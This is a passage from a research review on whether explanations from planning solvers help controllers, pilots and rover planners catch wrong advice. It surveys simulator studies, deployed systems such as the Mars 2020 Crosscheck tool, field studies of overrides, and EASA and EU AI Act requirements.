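Tests of model reconciliation are less suited to measuring whether people catch errors, because the method assumes the planner's model is correct. In an experiment published in 2019 by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and others, for example, participants played a commander outside a building who had to make sense of a rescue robot's plan. The experiment can show how people respond to a justified plan, but not whether they would reject one based on a wrong map.

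In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) showed people routes for a mobile robot that had to balance several objectives. Explaining what other routes would have gained and lost significantly improved people's understanding of the trade-off and their confidence in that understanding. This is relevant when the solver's objective differs from the controller's, because the controller needs to notice the difference.

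Eifler and colleagues tested their explanations of goal conflicts on 100 crowd workers in each of three planning problems. Users could ask why a plan did not achieve a certain goal and learn which other goals they would have to give up to achieve it. Users with these explanations found better combinations of goals than users without them. Fouilhé and colleagues later gave conflict explanations to everyone in their experiment and compared only ways of delivering them. They found that delivering the explanations through conversation did not significantly improve the plans.

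People in these goal-conflict experiments had accurate information about the conflicts and used it to look for a good plan. A flow manager negotiating with airlines does something similar, but noticing that the information is wrong is a different task.

### Mazes with an explanation that is easy to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance. The researchers tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong.

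In easy mazes, explanations made little difference, because people could find the exit themselves. In hard mazes, people who received an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more, and so did a larger reward for being right. The effect of the reward agrees with what Loft and colleagues found when wrong choices of vehicle became more expensive.

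A highlighted path through a maze is unusually easy to check, because the participant only has to follow it. In the vehicle task, the participant has to compare numbers in two parts of the screen and work out whether a mistake matters. This may be why explanations helped participants reject wrong advice in the mazes but not in the vehicle experiments, although no experiment has compared the two tasks directly.

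Some questions about a schedule can be checked by looking, as with the maze. For example, a timeline that shows when each aircraft lands and when it runs out of fuel would let a controller see at a glance that A can't wait seven minutes, but it would not show whether BCA is the cheapest landing order.

### How far the results apply to controllers

Nearly all the participants in the vehicle and ship experiments were students who had learned the task earlier in the same session. Professionals know their task better, so they may notice errors that a student would miss. They also have habits and responsibilities that students lack. An experienced controller might study an explanation more critically than a student would, or might skip it because the advice looks familiar, so it isn't obvious in which direction professionals' results would differ.

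The vehicle task also makes rejection unusually easy. There are only two plans, so anyone who correctly rejects Plan A has found the right answer. A controller who rejects the landing order BCA still has five others to consider, and with twenty aircraft the controller would have to ask the solver for another solution or build one by hand. People may be more reluctant to reject a plan when they have no alternative. A contrastive explanation that supplies a workable one could then help in a way these experiments didn't measure.

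After every mission, participants learned whether they had been right. Over 100 or more missions, this feedback let them form an accurate idea of how often the aid failed and what its errors looked like. Controllers get such feedback on some tactical advice, but rarely on strategic decisions.

Perhaps the greatest difference is the error rate. The aids in the vehicle experiments were wrong on 10 to 35% of missions or more, because researchers need enough errors to measure correct rejections. If an aid were wrong only once in 1,000 missions, about four in five participants would complete 200 missions without seeing a wrong recommendation, and the experiment would need thousands of people. The comparison of 65% and 90% reliability suggests that people become less vigilant as errors become rarer, but errors at 99.9% reliability would be 100 times rarer than at 90%.

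Participants in the vehicle task could also detect the errors using only the information on the screen, and the high-transparency display always showed the part of the calculation that had gone wrong. A display like this would not reveal a missing constraint, such as an unrecorded fuel limit.

Finally, participants in most of these experiments had no other task. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report that, in their group's earlier experiments, time pressure or a second task made people use the aid less well, and transparency did not offset this. A controller with a busy sector usually faces both time pressure and other tasks.

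## Simulator studies with professional controllers and pilots

Professionals may respond to an advisory differently from students, partly because they resolve conflicts between aircraft differently. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes an experiment in which undergraduates with three hours of training preferred to change altitude (72%), followed by speed (19%) and heading (9%). Professionals rarely change speed. Several research groups have therefore tested advisories with explanations on experienced controllers and pilots in simulators. Their studies are small and mostly measure whether people accept and like the advisories.

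### Three displays for one algorithm

The European project ARTIMATION tested different ways of presenting a solution to a conflict between aircraft at high altitude. In 2024, Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, reported the results. Their solver was a genetic algorithm, a heuristic that improves a collection of candidate solutions over many rounds:

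1. Each candidate is a set of flight paths, some changed and some left as planned.
2. The algorithm scores each candidate on how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are and how many changes of direction the controller would have to order.
3. It keeps mostly the best candidates, plus a few others so that it explores more of the possibilities.
4. It alters and recombines these candidates to make new ones, then scores them in the same way.

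The best candidate it finds becomes the advisory, which participants saw in one of three forms:

- **Black box**: the recommended paths, the instructions to give and their order, and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- **Heat map**: the recommended solution, with coloured areas for the other paths that the algorithm explored. Green marks changes that keep the aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart, and red marks changes that bring them closer than that.
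- **Storyboard**: a series of pictures that shows the solution step by step, a less efficient alternative, and what the controller would have to do after delaying the decision.

The heat map can answer some contrastive questions at a glance. A controller who wonders whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right can look at the colours on the left. However, where green and red areas overlap, the aircraft can pass only if the other one also turns far enough. An area without colour is also ambiguous, because the algorithm may not have tried it.

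The 21 participants were 11 experts and 10 students at the end of their training. (The paper's abstract reverses these numbers, but its description of the participants and a later paper on the same people both give 11 experts.) Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who now worked in research or training. For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the solution for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use themselves and answered questions. They saw three conflicts with each display, the first for practice.

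Participants rated the black box as more acceptable than the heat map (p = .033) and the storyboard (p < .001). The acceptance rating combined two statements, one about wanting to use the tool in future and one about liking the interface. Experts accounted for most of the difference, since students' ratings did not differ significantly between displays. Trust did not differ significantly between displays in either group. In interviews afterwards, all 11 experts and six of the students preferred the black box. Three students preferred the heat map and one preferred the storyboard.

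The experts said the black box was easier to understand and let them decide faster. Participants also worried that the heat map could hide important information on the radar screen. These objections are partly predictions, because participants dealt with one conflict at a time and had at least 30 seconds to study each solution. The time an explanation takes would probably matter more in a busy sector.

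The experts also disagreed with the solutions themselves. The algorithm tended to change the paths of only a few aircraft, whereas experienced controllers sometimes spread the changes over more flights so that no single flight is affected too much. The experts were unsure which criteria the algorithm used. Its objective seems to have differed from theirs, and a heat map of explored paths does little to reveal such a difference. A sentence such as "this solution minimises the number of turns and the extra distance" might have helped more.

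Participants identified one kind of error that the heat map could help with. If the algorithm's data left out turbulence on the recommended path, the controller could look for another path in the green area. With the black box, the controller would have to find an alternative without help. The experiment did not test this, because the solutions contained no planted errors of this kind.

Experts and students also reacted differently when the advisory did not match their own solution. The experts tended to assume theirs was better unless the algorithm could beat it, so they may reject a better solution. The students more often began to doubt their own and may accept a worse one. Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving out explanations when a controller has to decide quickly, and using them for training, debriefing and less urgent work such as planning. Their evidence for planning comes from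 what participants said, since every conflict in the experiment was tactical.

### A second analysis of the same participants

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, came to a more favourable conclusion about the heat map. They analysed data from the same 21 people but compared only the heat map and the black box. They report that participants had a lower mental workload and were more willing to use the tool with the heat map.

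They measured workload with electrodes on the scalp, using the ratio

$$\text{workload} = \frac{\text{theta activity at the front of the head}}{\text{alpha activity towards the back}}.$$

Theta and alpha are slow rhythms in the brain's electrical activity. As people make more mental effort, theta tends to rise and alpha to fall, so a lower theta-to-alpha ratio suggests less effort. The ratio was significantly lower with the heat map (p = .034), but the display accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the ratio, and differences between people accounted for most of it.

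| | 2024 analysis | 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | Black box, heat map, storyboard | Black box, heat map |
| Conflicts analysed per display | Two, after one for practice | One, after one for practice |
| Rating of future use and interface | Higher for the black box (p = .033) | Higher for the heat map (p = .048) |
| Workload from brain activity | Not reported | Lower with the heat map (p = .034) |
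| Experts' preference in interviews | Black box | Black box |

The workload result is compatible with the experts' preference for the black box. A heat map may save people the effort of imagining alternative paths, yet they may still prefer a display that resembles the tools they know. But lower effort isn't necessarily an advantage, since a controller who stopped examining the solution critically would presumably show less effort too.

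The two ratings are much harder to reconcile. Cartocci and colleagues' "willingness to use" combines the same two statements as Hurter and colleagues' "acceptability", yet the results are in opposite directions. Leaving out the storyboard can change whether a difference is significant, but not which of the other two displays has the higher average. The choice of conflicts is also unlikely to explain the discrepancy because, according to both papers, participants answered these questions in a questionnaire after finishing with a display. Unless the analyses used different answers for some other reason, one of the papers has the direction wrong.

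Cartocci and colleagues do not discuss the contradiction. They write that "some" experienced controllers preferred the black box, although all 11 experts had expressed this preference. The project has published its data, so other researchers could check the ratings. For now, the preference experts expressed in the interviews is the better supported finding, because both papers report it.

Both papers also compared brain activity on the left and right of the forehead, a measure meant to capture how readily a person accepts something. Neither found a significant difference between the displays. Cartocci and colleagues note that they had no data on how quickly or accurately participants resolved the conflicts, or how many errors they made. They suggest that a heat map could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but their experiment did not test this.

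### Advisories that match the controller's own solution

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, report that users rejected some valid solutions only because they would have solved the problem in another way. A designer could try to persuade such users with a better explanation, or have the solver propose what they would have done anyway. Researchers use the term "strategic conformance" for the similarity between an advisory and the controller's own way of solving the problem. "Strategic" here refers to the solving strategy; the decisions in these studies are tactical.

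An earlier project, MUFASA, tested an extreme form of conformance by giving 16 controllers advisories that were disguised replays of their own earlier solutions. Its main paper, *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2014), reports that the controllers accepted the replays more often than advisories that did not match their own solutions. They also agreed with the replays more and responded to them faster.

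Controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 24%, according to TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*. They may not always solve the same problem in the same way, or they may dislike advisories from any source, including colleagues. A rejection rate of about a quarter therefore need not mean that the advisories or their explanations are flawed.

### Varying conformance and transparency together

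The MAHALO project tested conformance and transparency in the same experiment. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues ran simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They excluded the data from two controllers because it contained errors, leaving 32 for analysis. Participants in Italy had an average of 21 years of experience, and those in Sweden had 17.

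In a first session, each controller resolved 36 conflicts, each between two aircraft. The researchers used these solutions to prepare two of the three kinds of advisory:

- **Personal** advisories followed the controller's own usual solution.
- **Group** advisories came from a program trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- **Optimal** advisories came from a program that ignored the controllers' solutions and tried to keep the aircraft apart with as little deviation from their flight paths as possible.

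Four to six weeks later, the same controllers received advisories for two of the conflicts. They saw each conflict nine times, with the same sector and traffic, once for every combination of advisory and display. The simplest display was a line showing the recommended heading. The second added a solution-space diagram, and the third also had a short text stating the solution and the intended distance between the aircraft.

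A solution-space diagram shows which headings and speeds are safe for an aircraft. Green rings represent the speeds it can fly at, and red zones cover the combinations of heading and speed that would cause a conflict. For example, suppose one aircraft is flying north and another west, both at 8 nautical miles a minute. Each is 40 miles from the point where their paths cross, so they would collide in five minutes. If the northbound aircraft turns right by an angle $\theta$ and keeps its speed, the smallest distance between them, in nautical miles, is

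$$d = 40\sqrt{2}\,\sin(\theta/2).$$

A turn of 10 degrees gives 4.9 miles of separation, 15 degrees gives 7.4 and 20 degrees gives 9.8. If the rules require 5 miles, then at the aircraft's present speed the diagram would show every heading within about 10 degrees of the current one in red. The controller can see that turns of 15 and 20 degrees are both safe, but still has to weigh the larger margin of the 20-degree turn against the longer flight. A controller who likes a margin of 10 miles would consider the 15-degree turn too tight.

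The amount of information displayed had no significant overall effect on the controllers' responses. Westin and colleagues write that, if anything, their data suggest that more transparency made the responses less favourable.

The effects of conformance were inconsistent. In one of the two Italian scenarios, controllers agreed more with the optimal advisories than with the personal or group ones. In one of the Swedish scenarios, they agreed less with the optimal advisories than with the other two. The optimal advisories differed between the countries. In Italy they came early, with a target separation of 6.6 or 7.7 miles, while in Sweden they came later, with a target of more than 10 miles.

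The personal advisories were also only loosely tailored to each controller. There was too little data to train a separate program for each controller, so the researchers looked for patterns in the six solutions each controller had given to the same conflict. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. A personal advisory could therefore differ from what the controller would have done at the time, as the rejected replays in MUFASA also suggest.

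Westin and colleagues then divided the controllers into two groups by how close their usual separation was to the optimal advisory's target. In one Italian scenario with the most detailed display, controllers who usually kept close to the target changed the planned separation by a median of 0 miles, and the others changed it by a median of 2.6 miles. In a Swedish scenario, the medians were 1.1 and 3.2 miles. As the display showed more detail, controllers whose usual separation was far from the target tended to respond less favourably, while the other group's responses stayed the same or improved.

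This is plausible because a line on a radar screen does not show that a 15-degree turn leaves 7.4 miles between the aircraft. When the distance is written beside the line, a controller who wants 10 miles can immediately see that the turn leaves less than that.

The evidence for the pattern is tentative, however. The researchers decided on the split after noticing that the controllers' preferences formed two clusters, and the groups had only seven or nine members. In one scenario, controllers within 1.0 mile of the advisory counted as close and those more than 1.1 miles away as far. Seven measures, four scenarios and three displays also allowed 84 comparisons, of which 11 were significant, when chance alone would produce about four. With the simplest display in one Italian scenario, the pattern was reversed, and the controllers with more distant preferences agreed more with the advisory.

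Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should increase acceptance of good solutions and decrease acceptance of bad ones, and that what counts as good depends partly on the controller. An explanation should therefore help controllers make an informed decision about whether a solution suits the situation, even if they then reject it. Westin and colleagues had originally expected transparency to make controllers respond more favourably.

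Informed decisions are a better goal than acceptance, but the experiment does not show that the controllers' decisions were better. A controller who widened the separation from 7 miles to 10 might have had a good reason, such as uncertainty about the wind, or might have lengthened a flight out of habit. The Italian controllers also had no button for rejecting an advisory. They could change the turn or change the altitude instead, but they had to act on the aircraft the advisory had selected. The Swedish version added a reject button, which let controllers act on the other aircraft.

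### The cost of agreeing with the controller

In a second set of guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) interpret MAHALO's results as favouring advisories with high conformance and low transparency. They argue that controllers don't need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing. But the controller is there to judge whether it is, and an advisory that matches the controller's own solution provides no independent check. Such an advisory may save time, but the controller may never learn that a better solution exists, as with a solver that stays close to past landing orders.

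Cocchioni and colleagues recognise much of this. They warn that imitating individual controllers could make air traffic control less efficient, and recommend checking personalised advisories against performance targets. They think a solver should look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences when that is reasonable, and explain the solution when it goes against those preferences. They expect explanations to be most useful when the system's solution differs from the controller's and the controller does not understand why.

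Letting the controller set part of the problem may be a better compromise than imitation. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust the separation margin while the solver optimises everything else. In the example with two crossing aircraft, a controller who set the margin to 10 miles would get a right turn of just over 20 degrees. The controller's preference would then be an explicit constraint, and the solver could report how much distance it adds.

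Imitation also works only for controllers who are consistent. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* suggests that more experienced controllers tend to be more consistent, though the samples are small, and one study had only eight controllers. If so, personalised advisories would be most accurate for experienced controllers, who probably need them least.

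### Pilots choosing diversion airports

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, a NASA study by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, recorded how much pilots checked a recommendation as well as how they felt about it. Twelve airline pilots each acted as a ground operator, a role that did not yet exist, and single-handedly diverted several aircraft whose planned airports were unavailable. Each pilot worked through six scenarios under time pressure, with six aircraft in each.

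A planning program evaluated the runways within 200 nautical miles of each aircraft. It took account of the weather, the distance, the length and condition of the runway, the terrain, the state of the aircraft and even the number of people living under the approach path. It then recommended the runway with the lowest estimated risk. The pilots saw the recommendation in one of three forms:

- **Recommendation only**: the airport, the runway and its length, the type of approach and the distance.
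- **With the chance of success**: the same information and the probability of landing at the first attempt, such as 55%.
- **With reasons**: all of this and a description of what had affected the risk on the way to the airport, during the approach and on landing.

The best runway offered an 80% to 100% chance of success for half of the aircraft, but only a 40% to 65% chance for the other half.

The pilots' trust increased with the amount of information and was highest when they saw the reasons, but they checked the source information less. When they saw only the recommendation, they looked up the weather report or approach chart behind it 62 to 65% of the time. This fell to 28 to 44% when they also saw the chance of success, with or without the reasons.

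The researchers also recorded how often pilots looked into other airports:

| | Recommendation only | With the chance of success | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk recommendation | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk recommendation | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Displaying a low risk roughly halved the pilots' search for alternatives, while displaying a high risk left it about the same. Adding the reasons for the risk made almost no further difference. The pilots could ask the planner to evaluate any other runway, which is in practice a contrastive question ("what about that airport instead?"). They asked it much less when the displayed risk was low than when it was high.

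This is sensible if the planner's estimate is right. But if the planner based a 90% chance of success on an out-of-date weather report, the pilot's best protection is to check the weather, and the display makes that check less likely. The students in the vehicle experiments who checked less when they saw more of the aid's reasoning may have faced the same risk.

Sadler and colleagues suggest that the pilots believed the planner's risk estimate but doubted that the planner had found the best airport. The distinction is reasonable, because checking one runway is easier than checking that no other is safer. A short list of the next-best runways, each with its chance of success, might have saved the pilots some of this searching.

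According to the paper's abstract and conclusion, transparency increased agreement with the recommendations, but the analysis found no significant effect. Agreement ranged from 73% to 95%. It was significantly lower for the high-risk recommendations, even though these were also the best available according to the planner, and the airports pilots chose instead were riskier by its estimates.

The interviews suggest that pilots did not always understand the planner's reasons. One pilot, for example, proposed a decision method for the planner that was nearly the same as the one it already used. Many pilots also disliked having to open several menus to evaluate a recommendation. They wanted the local weather reports on screen all the time, and the charts for the recommended airport to appear with the recommendation. This would make it easier to check the planner's data, which the pilots mostly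 had to take as given when they read the written reasons.

### Trust, preferences and wrong advisories

Other studies with controllers have also focused on how people respond to a tool. In *A multi-modal approach to measuring the effect of XAI*, Pushparaj, Reddy and colleagues (2023) built an aid that predicts which runway exit an aircraft will take and explains its prediction. They studied how the aid affected controllers' trust when aircraft left the runway in unusual ways.

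*Automation transparency and personalized decision support* tested a combination of conformance and transparency similar to MAHALO's with nine trainee controllers. The trainees perceived and used the two displays differently, which suggests that the form of an explanation matters as well as the amount of information in it.

More recently, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues designed an interface that shows what the automation is doing, what it proposes and who is responsible for each task, with brief reasons (*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*). They held workshops with expert controllers to work out what the automation should be allowed to do, how far ahead it should show its plans and when it should give explanations.

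ARTIMATION, MUFASA, MAHALO and the NASA study describe no deliberately wrong advisories, so none of them could measure whether participants would correctly reject one. The NASA study's design ruled out wrong advisories, because the planner always recommended the runway it had calculated to be best. The TAPAS trials did include malfunctions, and the controllers noticed every one, but all the controllers had the same display, so the trials could not show whether the display affected this.

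Planting errors in a study with professionals is difficult because their time is scarce. The controllers in MAHALO were available for only three hours, so the main experiment had to be limited to two conflicts. NASA's design would also have yielded too little data on planted errors. If one in six of its recommendations had been wrong, each pilot would have seen six wrong ones, or two with each display, and twelve pilots would have made 24 decisions about wrong recommendations per display. A simple comparison needs about 58 such decisions per display, which would take 29 pilots, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct rejections from 50% to 75%. Detecting a smaller improvement would take many more pilots.

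## Deployed systems, field studies and legal requirements

Simulator studies show how a few dozen professionals handle prepared conflicts over a few hours. Systems in daily use provide years of decisions about real plans, some made hours or days ahead. But nobody plants errors in a working system, and the organisations running it seldom give an explanation to only some of their staff.

### Why an activity is missing from the rover's day

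Science planners at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have to fit the Perseverance rover's driving, drilling and photography into each Martian day. The rover landed in February 2021, and by March they were using a scheduler called Copilot every day to plan when the rover would sleep and when it would heat its equipment, according to *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021).

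Copilot schedules activities in order of priority, giving each a time that meets its constraints, and never moves an activity it has already placed. It leaves out any activity that no longer fits. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, consider a missing activity harder to diagnose than a misplaced one. When an activity appears at an absurd time, a planner can usually see which constraint is missing from the model, but has no such clue when the activity is absent. They built a tool called Crosscheck to explain why activities are left out.

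Crosscheck first finds where in the priority order the missing activity stopped fitting. Suppose the activity ranks twelfth. Crosscheck tries scheduling it straight after the top six, and it fits. It doesn't fit after the top nine or the top eight, but it does after the top seven, so the eighth activity took the last suitable time. This search works because adding lower-priority activities never moves the others and normally just leaves less room. One exception is an activity that needs another to create the right conditions for it, for instance by stowing the drill. Crosscheck ignores such a requirement until the test includes every higher-priority activity that could meet it.

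Crosscheck then looks for the smallest sets of constraints that conflict at that point. It works out which times satisfy each constraint, then checks whether those times overlap for each pair of constraints, each group of three, and so on. For example, the rover may be allowed to start taking pictures only between 10:00 and 12:00, and only after a drive that ends at 12:30. No start time satisfies both constraints, so the planner can widen the window or move the drive. In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never saw a conflict involving more than three constraints.

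These conflicts resemble irreducible infeasible subsets, but they prove only that the activity doesn't fit around those already placed. If such a scheduler first placed aircraft A at minute 0, only A's placement would prevent B from landing at minute 1. A solver that could move A would find the order BCA.

An energy shortage may have no single cause, so Crosscheck lists every activity that used energy up to a chosen moment, from most energy used to least. In one example, warming up the drive system took 836 kilojoules and warming up the arm took 583. A planner could try moving one of these activities. The 2020 version also listed activities from before the battery was last full, which could not have contributed to the shortage.

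Agrawal and colleagues held weekly test sessions while developing the tool. The planners could usually tell what to change from Crosscheck's short notes alone, though terms such as "valid intervals" were unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background. The team did not compare these planners with others who lacked the tool, or count the mistakes it helped them find.

The explanations can also be faithful to a model that is wrong. On an earlier Mars rover, activities took on average 28% less time than predicted. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reports that Perseverance's ground model still predicted a lower battery level than the rover had. Crosscheck could therefore correctly report that the model predicted too little energy for an activity when the rover would have had enough. Planners can now mark activities as optional, and the rover carries these out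 only if time and energy remain. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, in which 96% of the optional activities ran.

### A planner that nobody can supervise in real time

Since October 2023, a planner aboard the rover has revised the schedule during the day. By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, it had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols and run its scheduling program 10,688 times, about 16 times per sol. Staff on Earth decide beforehand what the planner may do and study afterwards what it did, but they don't accept or reject each schedule.

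*Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) lists the explanation tool Crosscheck among the ground tools. Before the plan leaves Earth, Crosscheck can reveal that an activity won't fit. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes a diagnostic program for later investigation, which reruns the scheduling code from the conditions recorded on the rover and traces each step. This explains the algorithm, which suits engineers who are looking for a fault.

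Explanation was a small part of how the system gained acceptance. Connell and colleagues write that earning trust and agreeing on the new process were often harder than developing the software. They made the planner's early behaviour familiar by adding constraints that kept activities in their usual order and limited how far those activities could shift. They also hid some of the flight software's more complex constraints from human planners, who had to work quickly.

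The mission introduced the planner gradually. In its first trial on Mars, the planner controlled the rover for about half an hour and ran only dummy activities. More than 150 staff took a course with over ten hours of material, and an expert on the new planner worked alongside the regular teams for about six months. According to Waldram, operators came to trust the planner once they had got used to the constraints, the developers had validated the ground model, and the savings in time and energy had appeared. Of the mission's 159 anomaly reports between October 2023 and early 2025, 25 concerned the new system, and none led the team to stop using it.

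This record is good, although the people who built the system reported it. It can't show how much Crosscheck contributed, because the training, extra constraints, testing and tools were all introduced together. European flow managers came to trust their slot allocator, CASA, while still regarding it as a black box, so a record of good results may be enough for staff to trust a system, though not necessarily for them to notice an unusual error.

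### Shadow prices on the electricity grid

Some electricity markets publish a form of explanation with every solution. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, recalculates every five minutes how much each power station should produce. It publishes a price for each location, split into energy, congestion and losses in the lines. Suppose a station in the north can produce power for \$20 per megawatt-hour and one in the south for \$50, and the line between them is full. The price is then \$20 in the north and \$50 in the south, and the \$30 difference is the line's shadow price, which is the amount one more megawatt of capacity would save each hour.

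A trader or grid planner can see from this which lines cause high prices. But the prices are designed mainly to settle payments, not to help a control-room operator recognise a bad solution. A wrong line limit in the model would produce a wrong price.

### When people depart from the prescription

Field studies of overrides come mostly from warehouses and shops, where companies record both what the algorithm prescribed and what people did.

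*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm prescribed which box to use for each order and how to pack it. Workers departed from the prescription for 5.8% of packages, which on average made packing slower. They did so sometimes because they had information the algorithm lacked, such as that an item could be folded, and sometimes because the prescribed packing was too hard to carry out.

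The researchers then predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and had the algorithm prescribe a larger box from the start. In a randomised experiment, this reduced switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages and cut their packing time by 4.5%. Workers received no explanation in either group, so the improvement came from changing the solution. This approach is closer to the solvers that imitate controllers than to Crosscheck.

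*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) found that store managers in a supermarket chain regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The ordering system had a mismatched objective because it ignored the work of unpacking and shelving, and the managers' changes improved on its advice. The researchers used these changes to build a new ordering rule, but again did not test an explanation. The new rule spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock.

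Overrides did more harm at a car parts retailer, where Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment on merchants' power to override a data-driven stocking tool. They found that overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but helped with products whose sales were still growing. Past sales are plausibly a poor guide to such products, which would make the merchant's own knowledge more valuable. This study did not test explanations either.

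Payload, a space news outlet, reports that the language model Claude planned a drive for a Mars rover, and that engineers made minor changes to the plan based on images Claude had not seen. This is a single test with a language model, but as with some of the overrides in the warehouse, people changed the plan because they had information that the planning system lacked.

Transparency may matter to workers even if it doesn't change their decisions. Bujold, Parent-Rocheleau and Gaudet (2022), in *Opacity Behind the Wheel*, surveyed truck drivers managed partly by algorithms. Drivers who found the system more transparent tended to consider it fairer, and those who considered it fairer were less inclined to quit. A survey can't establish that transparency caused either difference, since drivers who like their employer may rate everything about it more highly. The drivers were also affected by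 the system more than they operated it, and the study did not measure whether anyone spotted a bad route.

### What European aviation rules ask for

According to Fennedy and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. EASA distinguishes operational explainability, which is for end users such as controllers, from development explainability, which is for designers and auditors.

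In its 2024 concept paper, EASA treats operational explainability as a human factors issue. It asks developers to design explanations that let the user judge whether an output is appropriate, and to match their detail and timing to the task. This goes beyond displaying the solver's reasoning.

EASA's concept paper is guidance and covers only machine learning, so it doesn't apply to conventional solvers. However, EASA observed that some applicants were moving towards methods based on explicit knowledge because of strict safety standards. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller places "search and optimisation methods" in this category and gives flow management and conflict resolution as example uses.

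Two later documents extend the framework:

- In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the consultation was to last three months. The proposal covers machine learning and leaves knowledge-based methods for later.
- In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds symbolic AI, which is EASA's other name for logic- and knowledge-based methods, and so would bring solvers into the guidance.

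EASA's AI rulemaking covers the regulations on air traffic management and air traffic controller licensing. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the agency as moving from its proposed general standards towards rules for particular aviation uses.

In a paper for a conference that month, EASA (2026) warned that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also proposed that AI tools may not need formal qualification if something else fully and independently verifies their outputs. A simple program could verify that the landings in a schedule are far enough apart, but, like a proof checker, it would not detect false data or a missing constraint.

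### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to ensure that the organisations using a system can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the arrangements for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also include information that helps explain the output. The article does not require a separate explanation for every solution.

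Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. Its design must enable them to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system.

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk uses include safety components in the supply of electricity and systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A solver that balances a grid or assigns shifts could count as high-risk, while one that plans parcel deliveries usually would not. The Act affects aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation law so that new aviation rules take the requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response.

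Under the Act's original timetable, most duties for high-risk AI systems would start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover would start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.

It is unclear whether a solver without machine learning counts as AI under the Act. The definition covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. A program that receives delay costs and landing times and returns the order BCA seems to fit. The Act's introduction mentions logic- and knowledge-based approaches, but excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Commission's guidelines from February 2025 include search and optimisation among the knowledge-based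 techniques, but exclude some systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods. A firm that runs a standard linear solver can thus reasonably argue that it is outside the Act. The argument is much weaker if the solver learns from past schedules.

### What the rules assume and what field records can test

EASA's guidance assumes that a well-designed explanation lets a user judge an output, and Article 14 assumes that a person with suitable information and tools can notice malfunctions. Researchers could test these assumptions using records from deployed systems, but override and acceptance rates don't show whether staff judged the plans correctly.

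To tell the difference, somebody has to find out later which plans were wrong, including the ones that staff accepted. A solver can help by comparing the alternatives again using the actual data. If A's delay turned out to cost 2 per minute instead of 1, the comparison would show that a controller who accepted BCA had missed an error. It would not catch an omission that nobody discovered.

An organisation would also need to introduce the explanation only on randomly chosen shifts. Alibaba's experiment shows that a company can randomise in this way during normal operations. In air traffic control, randomisation would be easier to justify for plans made hours ahead, because staff have time to correct a bad plan before any aircraft leaves its stand.
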